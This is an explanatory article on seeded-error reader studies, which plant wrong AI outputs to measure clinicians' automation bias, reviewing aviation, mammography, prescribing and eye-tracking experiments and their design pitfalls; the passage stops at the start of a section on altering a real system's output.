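# Seeded-error reader studies: measuring clinicians' automation bias with deliberately wrong AI outputs

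## What is a seeded-error reader study, and why plant errors at all?

A seeded-error reader study is an experiment that measures how often wrong output from an AI system leads clinicians into mistakes. Researchers gather cases with known answers, show clinicians an AI output with each case, and record what the clinicians decide. They make sure that some of the outputs, the seeded errors, are wrong. Hospitals that use AI in diagnosis usually leave the final decision to a clinician, partly so that somebody can catch the system's mistakes, and these studies test whether clinicians do catch them.

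In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program that outlines any region it scores at 10 or more on a 0-to-100 scale of suspicion. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the researchers knew the program had failed to flag. A reader who relied on the program would have judged them normal. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers (10 of 14) when working alone, but only 39% (between five and six) with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations on those cases with the AI, 0.44 a second against 0.47, which is consistent with a less thorough search but is weak evidence of one. The experiment was small, and the team asked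 others to treat the results with care, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The order of the rounds, if anything, favoured the AI, because the readers had already seen every case once by the second round.

### Terms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. The idea goes back to *Automation Bias*, in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their definition describes a way of thinking, but an experiment mostly records answers, so people can disagree about what a wrong answer proves.

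A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases whose true answers, called the ground truth, are known to the researchers. "Reader" is the radiologist's word for someone who interprets images, but it also covers pathologists examining slides and physicians working through written cases. Taib and colleagues took their ground truth from pathology results or three years of follow-up. Often, no evidence that firm is available. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, used a majority vote of three experts to decide whether an image showed an abnormality. When the ground truth is itself a judgement, some of the "AI errors" may be cases on which experts disagree.

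Two fractions describe how well a reader or a program does against the ground truth:

- Sensitivity is the number of diseased cases called diseased, divided by all diseased cases.
- Specificity is the number of healthy cases called healthy, divided by all healthy cases.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding inside the skull on emergency CT scans, reports both kinds of AI error. The AI programs missed 45 bleeds, or 4.09% of those present, for a sensitivity of 95.91%. A missed bleed is a false-negative output, meaning the AI reports no problem, or stays silent, where there is one. The programs also raised 293 false alarms, or false-positive outputs, on 12.65% of the scans without a bleed, for a specificity of 87.35%. The radiologists could see the AI results and raised only four false alarms themselves, so they must have overruled at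 least 289 of the programs' 293. Clinicians therefore do not always follow AI, and researchers want to know when they do.

AI output reaches clinicians in several forms. Some programs mark an image, as in the mammography trial and in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked at brain scans for bulging arteries. When the program marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the mark. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. Other programs give a number, such as the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, which pathologists estimated with AI help in *Stuck on Suggestions* by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026). Some suggest a category. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review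 by Sánchez (2026), describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading suspicion on a mammogram. Sánchez also reviews a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians working through case descriptions received written advice from a language model.

The form of an AI output affects how easily a clinician can check it. A reader can check a marked spot in a moment, but checking a paragraph of diagnostic reasoning takes about as much work as reaching the diagnosis unaided. Sánchez offers this as one possible reason why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested it directly. If a program only marks suspicious regions, its false negatives leave nothing on the screen to examine.

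### The cockpit experiments

The distinction between acting on a wrong output and missing what the automation failed to flag comes from aviation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied cockpit automation with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s, called the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A pilot makes a commission error by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, and an omission error by overlooking a failing gauge because no warning sounded.

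Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the alert display showed an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The test had no comparison group flying the same events without the automation, so it could not separate the automation's effect from ordinary human error.

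In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who did not. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates used a computer that simulated some of the tasks of flying. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

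The aid was then set to fail on twelve events. On six it gave no alert, and on the other six it gave a direction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events without alerts, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without the aid. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directions, about 65%. One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Blind faith does not explain this well, because on average the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

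The omission result is stronger evidence than the commission result because it has a control group, students without the aid who faced the same situation during the silent events. The false directions had no such comparison, since a student without an aid cannot follow its directions, so Skitka treated the 65% as a description of how often the error occurs. Medical studies can partly avoid this limit. A radiologist may see a tumour that is not there even without AI, so researchers can count how often that happens on an unaided read, a judgement of the same case made without any AI output.

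Across all 100 events in the experiment, the students with the aid scored higher, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, more than enough to outweigh their losses on the other 12. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick wrote in their abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid failed to flag but not of these totals. Judged only by the overall score, the aid would have seemed a success, and no one would have had reason to suspect that students using it missed two in five of the events it failed to flag.

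### Why an average over all cases is not enough

Most evaluations of medical AI report that kind of overall score. Clinicians read a set of cases with and without the system, and the researchers compare the two accuracies. If the system is wrong on a share *e* of the cases, the accuracy with AI is a weighted average:

accuracy with AI = (1 − *e*) × accuracy when the AI is right + *e* × accuracy when the AI is wrong

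A good system has a small *e*, so the second term nearly vanishes. Suppose clinicians are right 80% of the time on their own, 90% of the time when the AI is right, and only 40% of the time when it is wrong. With an AI error rate of 5%, their overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40, or 87.5%, so an evaluation would show a gain of 7.5 points. If wrong advice had left their accuracy on those cases at 80%, the overall figure would have been 89.5%. Wrong advice halves their accuracy on those cases but lowers the overall figure by only two points, a difference that is easy to lose in the noise.

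Studying only the cases where the AI went wrong doesn't help much either. If the AI has a 5% error rate on a test set of 200 cases, there are only ten such cases. A reader who gets four of them right could have a true success rate anywhere from roughly 17% to 69% (95% confidence interval). Some of the ten will be misses and others false alarms, so there may be only a handful of images for each type of error. Recruiting more readers adds answers about the same ten cases, so the results still depend on any oddities in those cases.

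A trial can be large enough to show that an AI system helps on average and still contain very few of the errors that a study of automation bias sets out to measure. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists judged 658 cases with and without the AI, which gave 5,264 matched pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. Suppose the AI had been wrong in 2% of those pairs, or about 105, and that in 12 of them the pathologist had been right without the AI but wrong with it. Reversing all 12 errors would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points, compared with the measured gain of 8.5.

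Less accurate systems make more errors to study. In the fetal ultrasound study, 13 physicians judged 750 images; with AI their sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. The AI disagreed with the ground truth in 12% of cases, and in those cases the physicians followed 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. Morisset and colleagues take the remainder, which the physicians got right, as a sign of useful collaboration with the AI. A hospital could equally well find the same figures worrying. They are following rates, the share of wrong outputs that the reader's final answer agrees with, and a following rate alone does not show how many of those readers would have made the same mistake without the AI, as many might have on hard images.

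The shortage is worse in screening, because disease is rare as well as AI error. Standard reading found five cancers per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews. If a program missed one cancer in ten, researchers would have to collect about 28,000 mammograms at that rate to obtain 14 missed cancers. Taib and colleagues put 14 into a set of 60. Such a collection is called an enriched test set because it contains far more disease or far more AI errors than clinical practice does, and enrichment makes the experiment practical. By planting errors, researchers can estimate the equation's term for accuracy when the AI is wrong, without waiting for errors to occur naturally when *e* is small. This doesn't estimate *e* itself, which researchers need from another source to work out how many patients the errors would affect.

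### Four choices in every design

Researchers can produce the errors in several ways. Taib and colleagues selected genuine mistakes of a commercial mammography program. Dratsch and colleagues used a sham AI, writing the outputs themselves and presenting them as the work of a system. Researchers can also mix false items in with true ones. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which pathology experts, labelling dividing cells with AI help, failed to reject many false labels that the researchers had introduced. Genuine mistakes are realistic, but they tend to fall on difficult cases. On the 14 healthy cases that the mammography program wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity was only 21% before they saw any AI output. It rose to 39% with the wrong marks on the screen, so the AI's errors did not lower the readers' specificity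 on those cases. Researchers can place invented errors on any case, including those a competent reader would normally find easy.

Researchers must also decide how many errors to plant. Skitka and her colleagues made the aid fail on 12 events in 100. Dratsch and colleagues gave correct categories for the first 10 mammograms and wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. In the British trial, the program was wrong on 28 of 60. Planting more errors yields more data per reader, but it also makes the system much worse than any a hospital would buy. For this reason, Sánchez concludes that such experiments show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong output but don't measure the size of the effect in routine work.

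Researchers must also decide what to tell the readers about the AI. The students in the flight simulation knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right, so their errors are hard to excuse. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product. Warning readers that the system makes mistakes may make them more careful than they would be on an ordinary working day, but if they have good reason to think the system is excellent, deferring to it may be reasonable.

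Finally, the researchers need a baseline. Skitka and her colleagues used a separate group without the aid, while Taib and colleagues used the same readers six weeks earlier. Rosbach and colleagues also had each pathologist work alone first, and counted what a review by Goddard and colleagues calls negative consultations, in which a correct first answer changes to a wrong one. Qazi and colleagues compared physicians who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases with physicians who received the model's unaltered advice. This last design measures the effect of the errors relative to unaltered advice, rather than to working alone. If physicians score 70% alone, 85% with good advice and 60% with bad advice, the bad advice lowers their scores by 10 points compared with working alone and by 25 points compared with good advice. Switching the system off would have avoided only the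 10-point loss.

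## How do researchers separate commission errors from omission errors?

An experiment that measures both commission and omission errors needs at least four conditions:

- False-positive outputs on healthy cases, which give clinicians the chance to make commission errors.
- False-negative outputs on diseased cases, which give them the chance to make omission errors.
- Correct outputs, which show how much the AI helps when it works. They also keep clinicians from concluding that the system is always wrong.
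- The same cases without AI, which show how often clinicians make the same mistakes anyway.

The condition without AI has to include both healthy and diseased cases, because clinicians working alone may rarely raise false alarms but often miss disease. Some studies measure only one type of error. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how readers responded to false marks on harmless blood vessels. Moderately experienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 14 of 30 readings with the marks, compared with 18 of 30 without them. These figures concern commission errors and don't measure how often the same readers would overlook a real aneurysm that the program had left unmarked.

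### Both errors in one prescribing experiment

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. The students used a simulated version of the software hospital doctors use to order drugs, which can show an alert when a prescription looks dangerous. Each patient came with a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was clearly wrong for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of these nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious. The other drugs were safe, and the researchers chose one of them on each list to receive a false alert.

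Each student worked through three scenarios without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. In the correct condition, the system flagged only the dangerous drug. In the incorrect condition, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged the safe one. Students could respond to an alert by removing the drug or by overriding the alert and giving a reason, and they could open a standard drug reference at any point. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference. The researchers randomly matched scenarios to conditions so that an unusually hard scenario would not always count against the same condition.

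| Support | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Lyell and colleagues call every miss in the middle column an omission error and every needless removal in the right-hand column a commission error. These terms are less accurate for the top row, because a student who misses a dangerous drug with no alert system running has made an ordinary prescribing mistake. Subtracting the top row removes these ordinary mistakes. Missed dangerous drugs rose from 49.1% to 77.8%, so the system's failure to warn accounts for 28.7 percentage points. Safe drugs left out rose from 7.4% to 64.3%, so the false alert accounts for 56.9 points. The paper reports these differences as "28.7%" and "56.9%" more errors, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, omission errors rose by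 58% and commission errors almost ninefold.

With incorrect alerts, students made more omission errors than commission errors. But compared with students' error rates when working alone, incorrect alerts raised commission errors by 56.9 percentage points and omission errors by only 28.7. Part of that gap comes from how poorly the students did alone. They already missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios, so a missing alert could cause additional errors only in the other 50.9%, and it did so in 56% of those. A false alert could cause additional errors in 92.6% of scenarios, and did so in 61% of those. If students who erred alone would also have erred with incorrect alerts, missing and false alerts misled the rest at nearly the same rate.

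The 28.7 points are the effect of a missing alert in the presence of a false one, because every incorrect scenario contained both faults. With the alert system on, students working through a list saw one alert, whether or not the support was correct. A student who had dealt with that alert may have assumed that the system had found the problem, and stopped looking. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reviews the evidence for a similar effect in radiology, where finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss another. On the other hand, a student who caught the false alert had good reason to distrust the system and check the remaining drugs. To measure the effect of a missing alert alone, researchers would have to put the two faults in separate scenarios.

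Interrupting the students with a dose calculation, or lengthening the list from three drugs to eight, did not significantly change the rate of commission or omission errors when the decision support was wrong. The effect may differ in size among experienced doctors treating real patients, because the students knew little about prescribing and their errors could not harm anyone.

### Silence, "normal" verdicts and misplaced marks

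A drug alert is easier to classify than output about an image, because the alert either appears or does not, and it concerns one item on a list.

A program can fail to flag a cancer by marking nothing or by labelling the whole examination "normal". Software used in German breast screening applies such a label. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see the label in their worklist before they opened the images, and some read all the "normal" examinations in one batch. A radiologist who passes over a cancer with that label makes an omission error, by missing a problem that the AI did not flag, and also a commission error, by acting on a wrong output. The form of the output probably matters too, since *The message matters* reports that changes to a yes-or-no computer recommendation affected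 how well people detected rare cancers.

The absence of a mark can act as advice that nothing is there. In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) had people without medical expertise search artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of breast cancer. The program showed a mark only if the participant clicked on a suspicious spot, and it had no mark for one cluster in ten. In the first of two experiments, the median participant reported a cluster at 92.8% of the true marks they uncovered, at 71.3% of the false ones, and after 1.2% of clicks that brought up no mark. Most of the unmarked spots they clicked were empty, so participants were usually right to move on. But when they clicked on an unmarked cluster, the program in effect gave them wrong advice that the spot was clear.

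Misplaced marks are also hard to score. Suppose a woman has a cancer in her left breast and the program marks a harmless cyst in her right. If researchers score whole examinations, the program was right, because it flagged a woman who has cancer. If they score locations, it made two errors, a false negative at the cancer and a false positive at the cyst. A radiologist who calls the woman back for tests because of the cyst gets credit for a cancer they never saw. One who correctly dismisses the cyst and finds nothing else has missed the cancer. Researchers can tell these readers apart only by asking them to point to what they found. Alberdi and colleagues used both unmarked and wrongly marked cancers in an earlier mammography experiment, and results from the two may differ.

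When the AI's output is graded, its errors also vary in degree. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave radiologists wrong categories on the BI-RADS scale. A 3 usually leads to an early follow-up scan, while a 4 or a 5 leads to a biopsy. Suggesting a 4 for a finding that deserves a 3 could cause an unnecessary biopsy, but suggesting a 5 instead of a 4 doesn't change the next step. A 3 for a cancer that deserves a 4 is a kind of miss, although the AI did report something.

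People's responses to such scores depend on how high the score is. In their second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues showed participants an overall score from 1 to 10 for each image, and spread the scores evenly over the images that contained no cluster. On these images, scores above 7 raised the number of false reports by more than a third compared with the same images without a score, while scores of 1, 2 and 4 lowered it by more than 13%. Researchers who want to count "false-positive outputs" on a scale like this have to choose a cut-off, which may differ from the one readers use.

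Studies also differ in what they mean by "false negative". In the mammography trial by Taib and colleagues, it is a cancer that the AI missed, while other eye-tracking studies use it for a cancer that the radiologist missed. From here on, the AI's error comes first and the clinician's second, as in "false-negative output, omission error". A wrong "normal" verdict and a failure to flag the disease both count as false-negative outputs, though a study that uses both should report them separately. A misplaced mark on a diseased case counts as a false-negative output at the lesion and a false-positive output at the mark. A shifted score counts as an error if it changes what the clinician should do next.

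### Why did specificity rise on false alarms?

The trial by Taib and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, has all four conditions: 14 cancers that the program failed to flag, 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, 26 cancers that it marked correctly, and six healthy cases that it left unmarked.

Sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the false-negative outputs, as automation bias would predict. Specificity rose on the false-positive outputs, although automation bias would predict a fall, since readers who trusted the marks would call more healthy women back. The median reader correctly cleared three of the 14 healthy cases working alone, and between five and six with false marks on the screen. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in sensitivity or the rise in specificity (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004, according to AuntMinnie).

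*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser credited the readers with good judgement about false marks. A visible mark gives the reader something to examine, and readers spent longer on cases with more marks, with a median of 34 seconds for cases with four or more and 25 seconds for cases with none. But good judgement about the marks would only bring readers back to the level they had reached alone, so it doesn't explain why they did better than that.

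One of the healthy cases suggests a reason. The program put three marks on this mammogram, two with a suspicion score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. This counts as a false-positive output in the trial because the program displays any region that scores 10 or more, yet a radiologist could easily take such low scores as reassurance. Readers may also have dropped their own suspicions about areas the program left unmarked. This habit prevents false alarms on a healthy breast but causes misses when the program leaves a cancer unmarked. If so, the readers relied on the AI in both groups of cases, and the rise in specificity does not show that they were unaffected by it.

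The order of the sessions allows another explanation. Every reader worked alone first and with the AI six weeks later, so comparing the sessions can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of anything else that changed in between. If readers had become less willing to call women back by the second session, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is the pattern the trial found. The 26 correctly marked cancers could serve as a partial check, because a general reluctance to call women back would tend to lower sensitivity there too, though the correct marks would counteract it.

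Researchers can guard against changes between sessions by having half the readers start with the AI. Du-Crow and colleagues split their participants this way, and Lyell and colleagues randomly assigned students to do the scenarios without alerts first or last. With ten readers, each group would have only five, but a change between sessions would make the AI look better in one group and worse in the other, so its effects would roughly cancel out in the average. A six-week gap may be long enough for readers to forget individual mammograms, but it doesn't correct for a change in how readily they call women back.

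### Looking less, or seeing and dismissing?

A reader who misses an unflagged cancer may never have looked at it, or may have looked and decided it was harmless. Automation bias could cause either, because readers may rely on the AI instead of searching for evidence or weighing it. Requiring radiologists to inspect the whole image before they see any AI marks might help in the first case but do little in the second.

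Eye trackers record fixations, the short pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes how Harold Kundel and colleagues used them to sort missed lesions on chest X-rays into three types:

- In a search error, the reader never fixates on the lesion.
- In a recognition error, the reader fixates on it briefly and moves on.
- In a decision error, the reader looks at it for longer, or returns to it, and still does not report it.

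In an early study of lung nodules by Kundel and Calvin Nodine, about 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. So the radiologists, who were reading without AI, had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

Researchers separate recognition errors from decision errors by how long the reader looked at the missed lesion, but the cut-off is a convention. Kundel and Nodine set it at 600 milliseconds. Kavuri, Gifford and Das (2026), in *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks*, set it at one second and counted repeated fixations as decision errors whatever their length. A single 0.8-second look at a missed lesion is therefore a decision error under the older rule but a recognition error under the newer one. *From “satisfaction of search” to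 “subsequent search misses”* adds that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so any single cut-off will misclassify some misses. The definition of a search error is less arbitrary, because it depends on whether the reader's eye reached the lesion at all.

The gaze results that Taib and colleagues report are less specific than this. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the fixation rate fell by about 6% when readers used the AI, while sensitivity fell by almost half. That drop in rate amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. A lower rate can also mean that the reader took longer over the case. Most importantly, a rate for the whole case doesn't show whether the reader looked at the cancer. The importance of a small drop depends on whether the lost fixation would have landed on the tumour.

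The lead author, Adnan Taib, drew a stronger conclusion from the figures. In remarks that Hall quotes, he attributed the undetected lesions to reduced search effort when the AI "failed to highlight the correct area". He also noted that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is some evidence against session order as the cause, since a general change between sessions should have appeared on the correctly marked cases too. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ, and only six cases tested the response to a correctly unmarked mammogram.

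In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a commentary for radiology trainers, Pesapane writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" and says readers spent less time looking at the cases that contained cancer. But the eye-tracking study's abstract reports the shorter fixations, 0.54 seconds against 0.56, on the healthy cases with false marks. The data are equally compatible with a less thorough search and with readers who saw the cancers, noticed that the program had not marked them, and dismissed them.

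Radiologists also look at less of the image when AI is helping them. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them cancer cases, both with and without a commercial AI program. The researchers planted no errors. With the AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but they looked at the actual lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one), rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though neither change was statistically significant.

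When a program usually marks the right place, a radiologist benefits from spending more time there and less elsewhere. This becomes dangerous when the cancer lies in a part of the breast that the radiologist now skips, but 150 ordinary cases include too few such cancers for the average to reveal the danger. Gommers and colleagues also sorted the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors, and found no significant difference between reading with and without the AI. They analyzed all the missed cancers together, however, and the same comparison restricted to cancers that the AI failed to flag would be more informative about automation bias.

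How the program presents its output may affect where people look. In this study the radiologists first saw a risk category for the whole examination and had to click to see the marks. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports the team's suggestion that readers searched as usual until they clicked, then looked mainly at the marked regions. This could explain why they found lesions no faster with the AI. Gommers said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that a low score "likely reassured radiologists". If so, the score acted as an explicit verdict of the kind described above, even with no marks on the image. In a small study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, boxes marked suspicious areas from the start, and the radiologists found lesions sooner but took longer over each image and looked at more of the lungs.

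Eye tracking is least informative about commission errors. A radiologist who accepts a false mark has usually looked straight at it, so their fixations resemble those of a radiologist who examined the mark and rejected it. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments outside medicine in which people followed wrong automated advice even after opening all the information that contradicted it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing".

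## How are the wrong outputs made?

Researchers can obtain wrong outputs in four ways:

- They can select mistakes that a real system has made.
- They can invent the outputs of a sham AI.
- They can alter a real system's outputs, for example by deleting its mark from a cancer.
- They can write errors into a language model's text.

The way a study makes its wrong outputs affects which cases get them, and so how often readers would have misjudged those cases without the AI. It also affects how closely the errors resemble those of a real system.

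### Selecting a real system's mistakes

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used a test set built around cases that R2 ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, had got wrong. In an earlier British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, the program had made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi's team wanted to know how often readers miss a cancer that the program has also missed, but the program had missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial.

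The new set had 60 mammograms, half of them cancers, which the program's maker supplied from the cases it had used to train the software. The team put the share of these cancers that the program missed at 50% in the abstract and 66% in the methods. Their table of cases supports the higher figure. The program marked the right place on 10 cancers, only wrong places on 11 and nothing on nine, so it missed 20 of the 30, or 67%. The sensitivities they report for these three groups, weighted by these group sizes, also average out to the overall results.

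Twenty readers judged the set with the program's marks. All had taken part in the earlier trial and knew the program as sensitive. The researchers didn't tell them that it would now do much worse. To keep readers from noticing, they gave the set the same number of cases as each of the trial's three sets, only a few more cancers (30, compared with 15 to 25), and almost as many correctly marked cancers (10, compared with 11 to 13). This seems to have worked on some readers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful.

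The match was not perfect, however. According to the table, 27 of the new mammograms had no marks, compared with between 7 and 13 in each earlier set. Nine of those 27 were cancers, compared with only one or two of the unmarked cases in each earlier set. A reader who had learned from the earlier sets that an unmarked mammogram is usually healthy was right, but the researchers then made cancer more common among the unmarked cases.

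The readers' average sensitivity was 52%, and they called back only 21% of the women whose cancers had no marks. Readers using the program in the earlier trial had averaged 76% sensitivity. This could be automation bias, but the cancers may have been hard to see. Software and people look for many of the same signs, so both can miss a faint tumour in dense tissue. In the earlier trial, the program's errors and the readers' errors were strongly correlated, as Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report in *Computer Aided Detection*, a later book chapter. The difficulty of the case is therefore a confounder, a separate cause that makes the program and the reader fail together even if neither influences the other.

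To separate the two explanations, the team ran a second study they had not originally planned. Nineteen other readers judged the same mammograms without the program, and their average sensitivity was 68%.

| Cancers | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All (30) | 52% | 68% |

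Both explanations were partly right. Readers with the program missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, but readers without it missed 54%, so the program's failure to mark them can account for at most 25 of those 79 percentage points.

The researchers then asked six senior readers from the second study to look at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. From their comments, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. The program had left four of these unmarked and had marked the other two in the wrong place. After excluding these six, the researchers found that sensitivity was 61% with the program and 73% without it, still a significant difference. For the unmarked cancers, sensitivity was 33% with the program and 54% without it, but only five mammograms remained in that comparison.

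Removing the six cancers narrowed the gap from 16 points to 12. If no reader could see them, both groups would have missed them equally, and removing them should have widened the gap. The averages imply that readers without the program called back these women roughly 45% of the time, and readers with it less than half as often. Some of the cancers may have been visible, and readers may also have called some of the women back because of a different spot. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) examined the readers' notes from the earlier trial and found that about 13.5% of the decisions to call back women with the less obvious cancers were based on something other than the cancer.

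The two groups of readers may also have differed from the start, because the team added the second study afterwards and could not assign readers at random. Readers with the program called back fewer women in every category, including healthy women and women whose cancers the program had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to call anyone back. The gap was much larger for unmarked cancers (25 points) than for correctly marked ones (9 points, not statistically significant), which suggests that reluctance was not the whole explanation. It still could be, because reluctance matters most in borderline cases, and many of the unmarked cancers were borderline.

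A paired comparison avoids this problem. In a study by Taplin and colleagues, the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without a detection program. When using the program, they were less likely to report visible tumours that it had left unmarked.

Difficulty is a confounder only when the aim is to find out what caused the misses. A hospital that wants to know how many of a program's missed cancers its radiologists will catch needs genuine mistakes, difficult as they are, because those are the cases its radiologists will face. Selected mistakes go out of date as the software changes. The maker of R2 ImageChecker released at least two new versions of its algorithms after the earlier trial began, and Alberdi's team had to make sure that the same version had processed the new cases.

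Accurate systems also give researchers few errors to select from. In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings. A wrong output also helps measure automation bias only if the reader might have been right without it. Rosbach and colleagues collected 560 AI-assisted estimates of tumour cells from pathologists, and found only 38 in which wrong advice had moved a correct first answer to the wrong side of a 25% threshold.

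### Inventing errors and rotating them

With a sham AI, like the one in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, researchers choose which cases get a wrong output and what that output is. The wrong outputs therefore need not fall on cases that are hard for both software and people, but they can fall too often on easy ones. An output counts as wrong only if the right answer is beyond dispute, so researchers tend to favour clear cases, which readers usually get right.

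Suppose that readers working alone are right on 95% of clear cases and 60% of difficult ones. The researchers put wrong outputs on the clear cases, which lowers accuracy from 95% to 75%, and correct outputs on the difficult cases, which raises it from 60% to 75%. If they compare the two groups, the wrong outputs seem harmless, although they lowered accuracy by 20 points. Using the AI's genuine mistakes can make wrong outputs seem harmful when they are not. If those mistakes fall on the difficult cases, accuracy is 35 points lower there than on the clear cases even when no output influences any reader.

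Collecting unaided reads of every case during the experiment itself would reveal both illusions. If researchers instead choose cases because a pilot group read them correctly, some will be cases the group got right by luck. New readers will do worse on those cases with or without an AI, and the drop will look like an effect of the wrong outputs.

Readers answer more of the clear cases correctly without AI, so wrong outputs can change more correct answers, but readers also hold those answers more firmly. Even with a baseline, an experiment on clear cases can therefore overstate or understate automation bias on the cases where real programs fail.

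Researchers can control for case difficulty by rotation, preparing a correct and a wrong output for every case and showing different versions to different readers. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians each reviewed eight chest X-rays with written findings and a diagnosis. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, chosen at random for each physician. About 66 physicians therefore saw any given X-ray with wrong advice, and about 199 saw it with correct advice. Radiologists did 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine did 38% better. The difficulty of the X-rays cannot explain these differences, because every X-ray appeared with both correct and wrong advice.

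Like Qazi and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues compared bad advice with good advice, not with unaided reads. They also counted an answer as correct if the physician rejected a wrong diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was wrong too. "Accuracy" on those cases is therefore the share of physicians who rejected the advice.

Rotation requires a correct and a wrong output for each case, but a real program gives only one output. Rotation therefore works best with invented errors, although researchers could pair a genuine mistake with a corrected version. Lyell and colleagues rotated their prescribing scenarios in the same way.

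### Altering a real system's output

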